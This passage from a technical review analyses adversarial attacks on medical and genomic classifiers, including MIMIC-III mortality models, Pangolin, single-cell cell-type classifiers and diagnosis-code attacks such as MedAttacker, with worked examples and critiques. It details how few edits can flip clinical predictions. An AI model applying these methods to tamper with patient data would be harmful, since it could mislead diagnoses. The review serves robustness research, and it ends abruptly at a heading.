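The experiment used MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital's intensive-care units between 2001 and 2012. Sun and colleagues prepared 37,559 records, each with 19 hourly measurements over 48 hours, or 912 entries. Six are vital signs, such as heart rate, and 13 are laboratory results. The model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a record hour by hour and carries a summary of earlier hours forward.

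The model's AUC was 0.909, a good result at the time, and it identified 81% of the patients who died. But only 41% of the patients it predicted would die actually died. Sun and colleagues attacked only records that the model had classified correctly.

Changing about 3% of the entries (about 27 of 912), each by less than 15% of its range, was enough to flip the prediction for more than half of the patients whom the model correctly predicted to survive. If the sodium values ran from 125 to 150 mmol/L, for example, a changed sodium value would move by less than 4 mmol/L.

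Flips with even fewer changes may well exist. Sun and colleagues ran the attack on each record with several values of λ and kept the result with the lowest score on

D = √(M² + 2P²)

where M is the largest change and P is the share of entries changed. They gave P² double weight because they cared more about changing few entries. But M is usually so much larger than P that it still dominates. Changing 9 entries by up to 0.20 gives a score of 0.20, while changing 91 entries by up to 0.10 gives 0.17. The formula would therefore discard the flip with 9 changes.

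Comparing results for different values of λ also showed a trade-off between the number of entries changed and the size of the largest change. The largest change had to be big when the attack changed only a few entries. As the attack changed more, the largest change fell quickly at first and then levelled off. A linear model with weights of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 behaves similarly. To lower its score by 1, an attacker must move one feature by 0.25, two by 0.17 each, three by 0.14 or all four by 0.13. Including the later features reduces the required change only slightly because their weights are small.

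The number of real measurements an attacker would have to falsify is harder to determine. Sun and colleagues filled gaps in the data with each patient's average, so many of a patient's 48 sodium values, for example, are not test results. An attacker who altered one laboratory result would therefore also shift the filled-in values for other hours, while changing only the value at hour 47 might require access to the table after the gaps were filled. The attack treats all 912 entries as independent, which overstates an attacker's freedom in some ways and the number of necessary edits in others.

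### Which measurements, and when

Flipping a prediction from death to survival was harder than the reverse. This is mildly reassuring, because making a dying patient look safe is the more dangerous error. Sun and colleagues plotted this difference but didn't explain it. One possible cause is that the model was trained on equal numbers of survivors and deaths, although only 11% of the patients died. That balance makes the model predict death more readily and may leave more survivors close to the threshold.

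They also gave each measurement a susceptibility score. For each hour, they multiplied the largest change the attack made in any patient by the share of patients whose value it changed, then added the 48 results. The table shows the ranks of six of the 19 measurements, with their scores in brackets.

| Measurement | From survival to death | From death to survival |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 1st (0.64) | 2nd (1.48) |
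| PaCO₂ | 2nd (0.61) | 9th (0.43) |
| Glucose | 4th (0.51) | 16th (0.13) |
| Creatinine | 5th (0.46) | 1st (1.95) |
| Lactate | 16th (0.08) | 3rd (0.72) |
| Temperature | 18th (0.05) | 19th (0.04) |

Sodium ranks near the top in both directions, but the ranks of most other measurements depend heavily on the direction of the attack, so a single list of "susceptible measurements" would hide this difference. The score for PaCO₂ in the second column varied greatly across five repetitions of the experiment.

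The attack sometimes changes values in an unexpected direction. For one patient whom the model predicted would survive, it changed the prediction to death by raising PaCO₂ and lowering sodium and creatinine. Doctors usually worry about high creatinine because it suggests that the kidneys are failing. Low creatinine can reflect muscle wasting, which is also a bad sign, so the model may have learned a real sign of risk, but it may equally have learned a quirk of the data that a doctor would dismiss.

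The attack mostly changed measurements from recent hours. PaCO₂, albumin and glucose in the final hour were the entries most susceptible to attacks that flipped the prediction from survival to death, although breathing rate, oxygen saturation and sodium mattered more at earlier hours. Sun and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to the LSTM's gradual forgetting. The data preparation probably contributes too, because the median record covered only 32 hours and they padded the start of short records with placeholders to reach 48. At least half of the patients therefore had no real measurements in the first 16 hours for an attack to change.

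Timing could reverse the effect of an error. In the two patients described in detail, a sodium value that was too high pushed the prediction towards survival if it came several hours beforehand, but towards death if it came in the last hour. This could happen if the model responds to whether sodium is rising or falling, since raising an early value makes sodium appear to rise less or fall more afterwards.

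### A guide for doctors and nurses

Sun and colleagues wanted to show hospital staff which entries could change a prediction if somebody measured or recorded them wrongly, so that a nurse could check those entries with extra care. They also suggest using the scores to decide how often to repeat expensive blood tests. A doctor would make a first prediction at admission and then repeat the susceptible measurements more often than the others.

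The first suggestion is sensible for a single patient close to the threshold. If a small change to the latest sodium value flips the prediction, repeating the test is cheap. But the attack changes about 27 entries together, in whichever directions do the most harm, while an ordinary mistake usually affects one. An error in just one of those entries may be harmless. A better check for ordinary mistakes would change one measurement at a time by a realistic error.

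Another problem with the susceptibility score is that it rises when the attack makes a large change to an entry, yet the entries that most need careful measurement are those where a small error is enough to change the prediction. One unusual record can also raise the score, because the score uses the largest change in any patient.

Using the scores to schedule blood tests would be riskier. The scores describe one model's predictions of death, and a measurement that hardly affects those predictions can still be essential for treatment. Temperature, for example, ranked last or next to last, but clinicians still need to check patients for fever. Sun and colleagues did not test either use with hospital staff.

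### Genotypes and DNA sequences

A laboratory value can move by 0.05 of its range, but a genotype is often recorded as 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies of a genetic variant a person carries at each position. Mas Montserrat and Ioannidis (2023) studied attacks on this kind of data in *Adversarial Attacks on Genotype Sequences*. Soft thresholding doesn't work directly on genotypes because it would produce impossible values, such as 0.05 copies of a variant.

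An attacker can still use the gradient to choose among permitted changes, multiplying it by the size of each change to estimate the effect on the score. If the gradient at one position is 0.3, going from 0 copies to 2 should raise the score by about 0.6. This estimate may be poor because the change is large, so the attacker would use it to rank the changes and then run the model on the best few.

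With DNA sequences, the attacker swaps one letter for another. *Enhancing genomic foundation model robustness* describes tests on a model that decides whether a stretch of 300 letters is a promoter. Changing two or three letters was often enough to flip the model's answer. There are 900 ways to change one letter, about 400,000 ways to change two and about 120 million ways to change three. An attacker can easily try all 900 one-letter changes, but a ranking saves a great deal of work when changing three letters.

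Two or three changes to the roughly 30,000 letters of a SARS-CoV-2 genome can also be enough to mislead a classifier. *Vulnerability of pangolin SARS-CoV-2 lineage assignment to adversarial attack* tested Pangolin, a tool that health agencies used during the pandemic to assign samples to lineages, the branches of the virus's family tree. The attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on ordinary lineages when Pangolin relied on its machine-learning model. It almost never succeeded on variants of concern, because Pangolin used two additional programs for those.

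These models don't diagnose patients, and changing a letter may also change the right answer, since a mutation can disable a promoter. The Pangolin result is stronger evidence of an error because two or three changes in 30,000 letters would seldom turn one lineage into another, unless they fell on the mutations that define a lineage.

### Fewer changes, or changes that belong together

Since 2018, researchers have looked for better stand-ins for the number of changed features. *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the count with the sum, over all features, of

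d² / (d² + σ)

where d is the change to one feature and σ is a small positive number. With σ at 0.001, a change of 0.01 costs 0.09, a change of 0.1 costs 0.91 and a change of 0.5 costs almost 1. An L1 penalty would charge five times as much for 0.5 as for 0.1. Under the newer formula, an attacker has little to gain from splitting one large change into several moderate ones. The attack alternates between flipping the prediction and reducing this cost.

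How well such methods work depends on the attack they are combined with. The attack in *CaFA* (2025) first changes features with projected gradient descent and then removes the unnecessary changes. The second step cut the number of changed features by up to half, and successful attacks changed 15% to 30% of the features on average.

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025), by contrast, largely failed to reduce the number of features its attack changed. The attack uses a variational autoencoder to keep altered records realistic. Penalizing a smooth version of the count left the average at 4.6 to 4.9 changed features, however strong the penalty. Undoing changes one by one reduced the number for only one combination of dataset and model. The paper concludes that most of the changes were essential, but this applies only to the records the attack had already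 produced. A search that started from the original record might have changed the prediction by altering fewer features.

The July 2026 method from Kuriabov and colleagues, which favours changing correlated features together, gives each pair of features with correlation ρ the penalty weight

W = 1 − |ρ| / (largest |ρ| in the table)

If systolic and diastolic blood pressure are the most strongly correlated pair, with a correlation of 0.7, changing both adds nothing to this penalty. If the correlation between systolic pressure and sodium is 0.07, that pair has a weight of 0.9. A separate penalty on squared changes keeps the altered record close to the original.

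Kuriabov and colleagues designed this method to explain a model's mistakes. They start with a record that the model misclassifies and search for a change that corrects the classification. An attack runs the same search in the opposite direction. The table gives the average number of features changed on three of their seven datasets, for records that needed a typical amount of change.

| Dataset | Features | Correlated groups | Smooth count only | Squared changes only |
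|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 7.5 | 21.7 | 28.2 |
| Insurance customers | 85 | 13.8 | 30.0 | 80.7 |
| Iris flowers | 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Directly penalising the number of changed features led, surprisingly, to 21.7 changes on the breast-cancer data, nearly three times as many as with correlated groups. The poor result reflects the search more than the classifier. Unlike soft thresholding, the optimiser rarely returns a feature to exactly its original value, so the researchers undid every change smaller than 0.05 standard deviations at the end and counted the rest.

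Every attack in the benchmark altered more than 80% of the features in the same kind of breast-cancer table, but these results show that changing a quarter of them can be enough, at least for some records. The comparison isn't exact, because misclassified records often lie close to the threshold and so need less change than a typical patient's record.

The penalty ignores the direction of each change, even though changing correlated features together should make a record more believable. Raising systolic pressure and lowering diastolic pressure incurs the same penalty as raising both, although the first combination is much stranger. FENCE, an attack that Dyrmishi and colleagues describe, also groups related features, but after changing the one with the largest gradient, it updates the features that depend on it to keep the record consistent.

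All these methods need a gradient, which tree ensembles don't provide. To attack a published cell-type classifier, *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis* replaced its random forest with a support vector machine, which has a gradient. The attack greatly reduced the support vector machine's performance, but this doesn't show how it would have affected the original random forest.

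Kuriabov and colleagues instead trained a neural network to imitate each tree-based model, searched for changes that flipped the imitation's prediction, and checked them on the original. In their test on 100 images of digits, with the most generous limit on changes, they could make a convolutional network misread practically every image as any other digit. With a random forest, they succeeded for only about 3% of the possible pairs of image and wrong digit. The forest may be more robust, but the gap could also be partly due to the method. The search had direct access to the convolutional network, while for the forest it could find only the flips that the imitation's gradient led to.

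## Finding single genes by querying the classifier

An attacker who can query the real classifier can change a gene's value, run the classifier and check whether the prediction changes. This requires neither the classifier's gradient nor an imitation model that has one. *adverSCarial* (Fievet, Broséus and colleagues, 2025) describes a free software package that automates such tests for single-cell classifiers.

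These classifiers predict a cell's type, such as B cell or macrophage, from its gene-expression profile. Measurements from one cell are noisy, so researchers often group similar cells into clusters and label each cluster. The package changes a gene in every cell of a cluster and counts the attack as successful if the cluster's label changes. Changing one gene in a cluster of 1,917 tumour cells therefore alters 1,917 values in the data, although k is only 1 for each cell.

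### Ways to change a gene

| Change | New value in each cell of the cluster |
|---|---|
| Switch off | the gene's 1st percentile across all cells in the dataset |
| Switch on | the gene's 99th percentile across all cells |
| Shift by deciles | the old value moved up or down by 1 to 10 tenths of the gene's distribution |
| Random | any value between the gene's minimum and maximum |
| Aberrant | a huge positive or negative number |

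The paper sets aberrant values at plus or minus 100,000 times the highest value in the dataset. The package manual, *adverSCarial, generate and analyze the vulnerability of scRNA-seq classifier to adversarial attacks* (Fievet and Hergalant, 2025), gives 10,000 times the gene's own maximum. The difference probably matters little, since no cell could produce either value.

The percentile changes are more realistic because they stay within the range of real cells, but they sometimes do nothing. If a gene is inactive in more than 99% of cells, which is common in single-cell data, its 99th percentile is the value of an inactive gene. Setting the gene to that value leaves most cells unchanged, so the attack can miss a rarely active gene that would flip the label at a higher value.

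### Testing genes in groups

Most classifiers need more than 10 seconds to label a cluster on an average computer, so testing about 20,000 genes one at a time would take around 55 hours. The package saves time by testing them in groups, much as a laboratory can pool blood samples and test people individually only if the pool is positive:

1. Divide the genes into 100 bins of about 200 genes each.
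2. Change all the genes in one bin and run the classifier. If the label stays the same, discard the bin.
3. If the label changes, split the bin in half and test each half in the same way, until a single gene remains.

Fievet and colleagues estimate that finding one gene takes 114 runs, or less than 20 minutes. They add 100 runs, one per bin, to log₂(20,000), which is about 14. But the halving starts from a bin of 200 genes, so it needs 8 rounds. Testing both halves in each round takes 16 runs, for a total of 116. That is still less than 1% of the 20,000 runs needed to test every gene.

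Real searches often took longer than 20 minutes. On a laptop, searching for genes that would fool the classifier scType when switched off took 4 minutes for a cluster of 72 blood cells, but 2 to 4 hours for three clusters of 505 to 1,627 cells. Each additional gene that fools the classifier also adds time, because the program has to locate it within its bin.

### Genes that cancel out or act together

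Unlike pooled blood samples, the effects of genes in the same bin can cancel out. Suppose a cluster's label flips when the score of a wrong cell type rises by more than 2. Changing gene A raises that score by 3, and changing gene B lowers it by 2. Gene A alone is enough for an attack, but if both genes are in the same bin, the score rises by only 1. The search then discards the bin and misses gene A.

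The search starts with 100 bins instead of one because one gene can compensate for another when a test changes many genes at once. Fievet and Hergalant give the example of a test that changes 5,000 genes. Smaller bins make compensation less likely but require more runs.

Genes can also act jointly. If genes C and D each raise the score by 1.5, changing both flips the label but changing either one does not. When they share a bin, the search keeps splitting it until C and D are in different halves. Neither half flips the label, so the search returns nothing. That is correct for a search for single genes, but the attacker misses a pair that would flip the label. When C and D are in different bins, the search never changes them together.

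Testing all of the roughly 200 million pairs of 20,000 genes would take more than 60 years at 10 seconds per pair. The package instead has a mode that tries every combination of changes to a short list of genes, in practice fewer than ten. Another mode tries random combinations until one changes the label, then looks for a smaller combination that still changes it.

Any gene that the single-gene search reports is enough for a successful attack, because the last step tests it alone. However, by default the package counts an attack as successful even if it leaves the cluster with no label, which is usually less dangerous than a wrong label.

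### Five classifiers

Fievet and colleagues used four public datasets. One has about 2,700 blood cells from a healthy donor. Two have about 10,000 cells each, one from a patient whose breast cancer had spread to a lymph node and the other from a patient whose breast cancer had spread to the liver. The fourth has about 10,800 fetal kidney cells from six donors. The researchers trained classifiers on half of the cells and attacked the classifiers on the other half.

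Three of the classifiers were already published: scType, CHETAH and scAnnotatR. The researchers built the other two, a random forest called scRF and a neural network called scMLP. This table shows how many single-gene attacks succeeded on the blood data, added up over nine cell types:

| Classifier | Method | Shift up by five deciles | Switch on or off | Aberrant values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scType | lists of marker genes | 7 | 185 | more than 1,500 |
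| CHETAH | hierarchy of cell types | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| scAnnotatR | support vector machines | 0 | 6 | 80 |
| scRF | random forest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| scMLP | neural network | 0 | 0 | about 200,000 |

scType was the easiest to fool with realistic values. It scores cells using lists of marker genes, whose activity or inactivity is typical of a cell type. Switching on the gene ICAM1 in naive B cells, a kind of white blood cell, made scType label them as endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. ICAM1 codes for a protein that helps white blood cells stick to vessel walls, so the gene is a reasonable marker for endothelial cells. But B cells can make the protein too, and Fievet and colleagues note that changing one gene typically shouldn't be enough to change a marker-based classifier's prediction.

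In a separate test on all the blood cells, an average of 12 genes per cluster could fool scType when switched on, but only one when switched off. No gene worked on platelets either way. When genes were set to huge positive values, the average was 151, ranging only from 144 to 158 across clusters. These may be the genes on scType's marker lists, since an enormous value for any marker would dominate the score.

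The neural network behaved very differently. Realistic changes to single genes never fooled it, but aberrant values usually did. The blood data cover about 13,700 genes, so nine cell types and two kinds of aberrant value gave about 247,000 possible attacks, and roughly four in five worked.

This works because a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights. A gene with a value of 3 and a weight of 0.001 adds only 0.003 to a sum. Multiplying the value by 100,000 raises that to 300, which outweighs everything else in the sum. Almost any gene can therefore work, even one that normally has little effect.

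In the random forest, setting a gene to 300,000 has no more effect than setting it just above its highest threshold. The forest also combines the votes of 500 trees, and each split considers only about 117 randomly chosen genes, so different trees rely on different genes. Changing one gene affects only the trees that use it, which are usually too few to change the outcome.

Fievet and colleagues also use thresholds to explain why CHETAH resisted most attacks. This explanation is less convincing, because the branches of CHETAH's tree separate groups of cell types instead of comparing single genes with cut-offs.

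A simple range check would remove aberrant values before they reached the classifier. If we count only the realistic changes, the neural network resisted single-gene attacks as well as the random forest did. But each model is only one example of its kind, trained on 100 cells per cell type, and another neural network might be easier to fool.

### Was the new label wrong?

Some of these flips may be reasonable responses to the altered data. In *adverSCarial, generate and analyze the vulnerability of scRNA-seq*, a tutorial for the package, Fievet attacks a simple marker-based classifier while leaving 14 well-known marker genes unchanged. Switching on PF4 changed the classifier's label for dendritic cells to platelets. PF4 is platelet factor 4, another platelet marker that wasn't on the list of excluded genes.

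When changing one gene changes the predicted cell type, the result is better evidence that the model has learned something odd if that gene doesn't normally differ between the two types. Switching off RPS27 made scAnnotatR misclassify naive CD4 T cells as memory CD4 T cells, and changing ACTB caused the opposite error in CHETAH, but both genes differ significantly between these types in the blood data. Changing CAMKK2 made the neural network misclassify CD8 T cells as monocytes, although the gene showed no significant difference between them (adjusted p = 0.21).

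### Changing as many genes as possible

A classifier that gave every cell the same label would resist all single-gene attacks, but it would be useless. The package's max-change search tests for this insensitivity by altering as many genes as it can without changing the label.

The search first changes all the genes. If the label stays the same, the search stops. Otherwise it splits the genes in half and changes each half, first alone and then together with the genes it has already found safe to change. If the label stays the same both times, it adds the group to the safe genes. If not, it splits the group again. The genes left over are the cluster's "signature".

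The search can't try all 2ⁿ possible sets of n genes, and its result depends on the order in which it tests the genes. If changing either of two genes alone leaves the label the same but changing both flips it, the search keeps the change to the gene it tests first and puts the other in the signature. Testing them in the opposite order would give a different signature, so a gene missing from the signature can still affect the label.

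scType's label for naive B cells stayed the same when more than 99% of the genes were switched on, and the remaining nine genes formed the signature. Clusters with longer signatures tended to be vulnerable to more single-gene attacks (a rank correlation of 0.66). This makes sense for a classifier that uses lists of markers, because signature length and the number of successful attacks both partly depend on how many genes affect its score.

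Shifting every gene up by five deciles did not change the random forest's label for three of four clusters, one from each dataset. For the fourth, a cluster of kidney cells called podocytes, the signature had 7,183 genes. That is probably an overestimate, because the search stopped splitting a group once it was down to 1,000 genes.

Whether this is a weakness depends on the change. If a laboratory's equipment made every reading slightly too high, the classifier should ignore the error. But each of the five classifiers had at least one case in which all the genes in a cluster could change without affecting the label, and some of these cases involved aberrant values. A profile with such values doesn't describe any cell, so a good classifier should refuse to label it.

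### Estimating a gradient from scores

Both searches use only the label, so they don't measure how close an unsuccessful change came to working. The package's third main attack, cluster-based gradient descent (CGD), also uses the scores the classifier gives each cell type. It estimates the gradient by changing an input and measuring how much the output changes, a method called finite differences.

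For each cell, CGD raises one gene's value x by

step = α|x| + ε

where the attacker chooses α and ε. It then compares the effect on the cluster's current type with the effect on the runner-up, the second most likely type:

slope = change in the runner-up's score − change in the current type's score

If the slope is positive, CGD keeps the increase. If it is negative, CGD lowers the gene by the same step instead, and if it is zero, CGD leaves the gene alone. In this invented example, a cell starts with a score of 0.60 for B cell, its current type, and 0.30 for T cell, the runner-up:

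| Gene raised | B cell score | T cell score | Slope | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.55 | 0.34 | +0.09 | raise |
| Q | 0.62 | 0.27 | −0.05 | lower |
| R | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | leave |

CGD goes through the genes one by one, starting with those that best distinguish the cell types, until the cluster's label switches to the runner-up. Lowering gene Q is a guess, because CGD has tested only the effect of raising it. The guess is right for a linear model, but a tree may have a threshold above the gene's current value and none below it, in which case lowering the gene has no effect.

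CGD can attack a random forest directly because its steps can be big enough to cross the forest's thresholds, while ZOO's changes are usually too small to cross them. Of the five classifiers, only CHETAH was ineligible for CGD.

The next table shows what it took to change the label of a cluster of monocytes in the blood data, with α and ε both set to 1.

| Classifier | Genes tested | Genes changed |
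|---|---|---|
| scType | 18 | 4 |
| scAnnotatR | 23 | 9 |
| scRF (random forest) | 374 | 290 |
| scMLP (neural network) | 296 | 296 |

The random forest, which could not be fooled by changing any single gene, gave a wrong label after changes to 290 genes, about 2% of the total. The minimum number of changes needed may be much lower, because CGD changes every gene that has even a small useful effect. Fievet and colleagues suggest skipping genes whose effect is below some limit, which would make the attack more efficient.

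### Bigger steps, fewer genes

The number of genes that CGD changes depends heavily on the size of the step. These are the results for the neural network:

| Cluster and new label | Genes changed, α = ε = 0.5 | Genes changed, α = ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Blood: CD8 T cells to natural killer cells | 151 | 3 |
| Lymph node: smooth muscle cells to fibroblasts | 2,121 | 43 |
| Kidney: mesenchymal cells to epithelial cells | 1,109 | 55 |
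| Liver: macrophages to monocytes | 1,806 | 65 |

For the liver macrophages, the larger step also cut the running time from 4 hours to 9 minutes. But the total amount of change fell much less than the number of genes. If the genes start from similar values, the total is roughly proportional to the number of genes times the step setting, which is 903 for the smaller step (1,806 × 0.5) and 650 for the larger one (65 × 10). For the kidney cells, these products are almost equal, at 555 and 550. Fievet and colleagues also observed that the sum of the changes did not differ drastically between attacks that changed a few genes a lot and attacks that changed hundreds slightly.

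The larger setting isn't realistic, however, because it changes a gene's value by at least 10 units, or 10 standard deviations under the usual scaling for single-cell data. The figure of 65 genes therefore reflects how the network handles extreme values more than how many plausible changes would fool it.

CGD could fool all four classifiers with only the ε part of the step, but with only the α part it failed against the random forest and the neural network within the limit of 500 tested genes. This may be because α changes each value in proportion to its size, so values close to zero hardly change.

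Fievet and colleagues also let CGD continue after the label had flipped, to see how performance declined. They measured how well the scores separated one cell type from the others. scAnnotatR's performance fell severely after CGD tested 500 genes with α and ε at 1. The random forest's fell only slightly after 4,000 genes with both settings at 10. This is consistent with the flip after 290 genes, because a cluster can lose its label while its cells still score higher for the correct type than most other cells do.

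### What a person would see

Researchers often check single-cell data on a UMAP plot, which places cells with similar profiles close together. Fievet and colleagues made theirs from the 2,000 most variable genes plus the altered ones. Changing one gene among 2,000 barely moves a cell on the plot, so the B cells with ICAM1 switched on still formed much the same group as before.

Heatmaps show each gene's activity as a colour. These included only the 100 genes that best distinguish the cell types, plus the altered ones, which made changes easier to see. A single-gene attack sometimes left a visible stripe, but the cell type's overall pattern remained. A max-change attack wiped out the pattern without changing the classifier's label, so somebody looking at the heatmap would know that something was wrong.

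CGD's changes could be subtle or obvious, depending on the step. To change scAnnotatR's label for a cluster of kidney epithelial cells, CGD had to alter either 15 genes slightly or 2 genes conspicuously.

The researchers judged by eye how noticeable the changes were, using heatmaps with tick marks at the altered genes. Someone who didn't know where to look would probably miss more of them. A program might miss fewer, because switching a gene on gives every cell in the cluster exactly the same value, while a gene's real activity varies from cell to cell.

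### From a cell type to a diagnosis

The five classifiers label cells by type, which is a step towards a diagnosis, but none of them predicts whether a person has a disease. A doctor might one day use the proportion of malignant cells in a sample as evidence, but would normally also have a pathologist's report, scans and the patient's symptoms.

The harm a flip could do depends on the two cell types. Macrophages can develop from monocytes, so the neural network's confusion of the two in the liver data would rarely matter to a patient. But CGD also made scAnnotatR label the same cluster of 205 macrophages as malignant cells by changing 28 genes with the smaller step. A mistake like that could affect treatment if nobody noticed it. CGD normally aims for the runner-up label, but the package also lets the user choose the new label, so an attacker could look for the most harmful mistake.

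### Label-only attacks on other tables

The single-gene search makes changes of a fixed size, but an attacker who sees only labels can also work out how large a change needs to be. Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, do this for tabular data in general. Their attack has three stages:

1. Expansion: make larger and larger random changes until the label flips, favouring features with high SHAP values.
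2. Bisection: test a record between the last one that kept its label and the first one that flipped, and repeat to close in on the boundary.
3. Refinement: move the features back towards their original values one at a time, undoing any move that restores the original label.

Bisection needs few queries. For the patient in the first invented diabetes model, the prediction flips when glucose falls below 107.2. The attacker starts out knowing only that the model predicts diabetes at 118 and no diabetes at 100. The model then predicts diabetes at 109, no diabetes at 104.5 and 106.75, and diabetes at 107.875. These four queries place the threshold between 106.75 and 107.875. Each further query halves the gap, so another four would narrow it to less than 0.1.

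Kazoom and colleagues tested eight models, including tree ensembles, logistic regression and language models adapted to tabular data, on five datasets. With a step size of 0.1 and at most 10 iterations, the attack succeeded 95.37% to 100% of the time. On the three easiest datasets, it always succeeded, after an average of 3 to 8 iterations.

These success rates are impressive, but ten iterations can take many more than ten queries, because bisection and refinement both query the model repeatedly and estimating SHAP values requires additional queries. If the SHAP values are computed from the model's probabilities, the attack isn't label-only.

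None of the datasets is medical, and in two of them, changing a record can change the correct answer. One describes the weights on a balance scale and their distances from the centre, which determine which way the scale tips. The other describes finished games of noughts and crosses, where changing one square can change who won. A success rate of 100% on these two datasets therefore doesn't show that the models made mistakes.

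## Replacing diagnosis codes in a patient's history

Diagnosis codes are categories with no values in between, so an attacker can't use bisection to find a threshold, as they could for glucose. The smallest change to a coded history is adding, removing or replacing one code.

A patient's visits are ordered by time, but the codes within a visit form an unordered set. Attacks on text are the most similar, because words are discrete like diagnosis codes, but every word has a position in its sentence.

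The number of possible changes grows quickly with the number of codes replaced. A history of 20 visits with about four codes each contains about 85 codes. If each code has ten possible replacements, there are 850 ways to replace one code and about 3 trillion ways to replace five.

Gradients can still rank the possible changes for testing, as they can for genotypes. To calculate the gradient, *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) temporarily lets each yes-or-no entry take any value from 0 to 1.

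### Saliency and attention

An, Xiao and colleagues (2019) introduced the Longitudinal AdVersarial Attack (LAVA) in *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data*. Earlier work had concentrated on laboratory values and images. LAVA targets models with an attention mechanism, which gives each part of the history a weight. It combines attention with a saliency score, which estimates how strongly a feature affects the prediction, to choose a few changes that people are unlikely to notice. Attention weights can also affect whether a change is detected, because some models display them to doctors as an explanation, and a doctor will probably check the codes with the highest weights first.

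LAVA reduced the target models' area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) from 0.5 to 0.08. AUPR is high when a model finds most of the sick patients and raises few false alarms. Random guessing gives an AUPR roughly equal to the share of patients who have the disease, so 0.08 could be no better than guessing, depending on how common the disease is.

Watson and Al Moubayed, in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, ran LAVA against RETAIN, a model that reads a history backwards and picks out the key visits and then the key diagnoses. Its accuracy at predicting deaths in the MIMIC-III hospital records fell from 81% to 43%. On a Chinese dataset its accuracy at predicting hypertension fell from 73% to 44%, but those records contain examination and test results rather than coded histories. Watson and Al Moubayed don't give the number of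 changed entries, so neither result shows how accuracy depends on k. (They also describe the original result as a drop in accuracy from 50% to 8%, which confuses accuracy with AUPR.)

### Choosing a visit, a code and a replacement

LAVA needs access to the model's gradients. Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MedAttacker*, designed a black-box attack that needs only the predicted risk. If F is the model's output and V is the whole history, the attack scores visit t and code c as follows:

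visit score = F(v₁, …, vₜ) − F(v₁, …, vₜ₋₁)

code score = F(V) − F(V without c)

For a patient whom the model correctly expects to develop the disease, MedAttacker then works like this:

1. Convert the visit scores into probabilities and draw a visit at random.
2. Do the same with the code scores to draw a code from that visit.
3. Try up to ten other codes from the same category and keep the one that lowers the risk most.
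4. Repeat until the prediction flips or the attack reaches its limit on changed codes.
5. Start again with higher probabilities for the positions where replacements worked well.

The last step is reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, and the reward is the change in risk. An attack that always took the highest-scoring code would try only one sequence of changes, while random draws let MedAttacker discover combinations that work better. (The printed formula for choosing a replacement picks the code that raises the risk most. For a patient with a correct positive prediction, this would defeat the purpose, so the formula must mean the largest change towards the wrong answer.)

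### A three-visit example

Suppose a model predicts heart failure when a patient's risk is above 0.5. It gives a risk of 0.10 for an empty history, 0.20 after the first visit, 0.50 after the second and 0.60 after the third. Each visit's score is the increase in risk after that visit, so the scores are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10. Dividing each score by their total, 0.50, gives probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%.

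| Visit | Code | Risk without the code | Code score | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hypertension | 0.54 | 0.06 | 20% × 75% = 15% |
| 1 | low back pain | 0.58 | 0.02 | 20% × 25% = 5% |
| 2 | chronic airway obstruction | 0.45 | 0.15 | 60% × 75% = 45% |
| 2 | alcohol abuse | 0.55 | 0.05 | 60% × 25% = 15% |
| 3 | chest pain, unspecified | 0.52 | 0.08 | 20% × 100% = 20% |

The attack draws the code for chronic airway obstruction and tries three replacements. Emphysema gives a risk of 0.57, bronchiectasis 0.63 and "other chronic bronchitis" 0.52, so it keeps the last, which gives the lowest risk. It then draws chest pain, and replacing "unspecified" with "other" lowers the risk to 0.47, which flips the prediction after two changes in total.

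Removing chronic airway obstruction would have flipped the prediction immediately, but a similar diagnosis carries some of the same risk. The code score measures the effect of removal, so it can favour a code whose replacements have little effect. Scores can also be negative, if a visit or code lowers the risk, and Ye and colleagues don't explain how they turn negative scores into probabilities.

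### How often the attack succeeds

Ye and colleagues used three datasets of insurance claims, and a quarter of the patients in each had the disease. They allowed the attack to change five codes in up to 20 visits, or about 6% of the codes in those visits. Besides RETAIN, they attacked HiTANet, which makes particular use of the timing of visits, and SAnD, a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models).

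| Attack and model | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAttacker on HiTANet | 23.05% | 21.89% | 26.83% |
| MedAttacker on RETAIN | 8.98% | 8.84% | 14.68% |
| MedAttacker on SAnD | 3.46% | 12.93% | 4.40% |
| MedAttacker, average | 11.83% | 14.55% | 15.30% |
| Random replacements, average | 0.99% | 1.25% | 1.21% |
| LAVA on RETAIN | 12.34% | 10.85% | 11.39% |

These rates are shares of all test patients, including those the model had already misclassified. They therefore equal the drop in accuracy in percentage points and are lower than attack success rates as usually calculated. The results also combine missed diseases with false alarms, which have very different consequences for patients.

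LAVA, using gradients, beat MedAttacker on two datasets but not on the dementia dataset. Ye and colleagues suggest that the dementia dataset was too small for the model to learn accurate gradients. This explanation isn't very convincing, because the dementia dataset was only 15% smaller than the kidney dataset. LAVA's effect here was also far smaller than the 38-point drop that Watson and Al Moubayed measured on MIMIC-III, so results for the same attack on the same model can depend heavily on the task and the permitted changes.

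Reinforcement learning seems to have contributed little. PWWS, a word-replacement attack on text that doesn't use it, had average success rates of 10.52%, 14.33% and 14.91% on the three datasets. On kidney disease, MedAttacker's lead over PWWS amounted to fewer than four of 1,686 patients. Choosing replacements by their effect mattered more. Without that step, MedAttacker's success rate against HiTANet on heart failure fell from 23.05% to 18.02%.

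In the same test, raising the limit from five changed codes to 15 increased the success rate to 30.52%. Keeping the limit at five but giving the attack access to 40 visits increased it to 31.33%, so a wider choice of codes helped about as much as tripling the limit.

SAnD, the one transformer tested, resisted the attack best on heart failure and dementia, but it was easier to fool than RETAIN on kidney disease. Ye and colleagues recommend transformers because of the heart failure and dementia results, but one model is not enough to judge transformers in general.

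### Without the category rule

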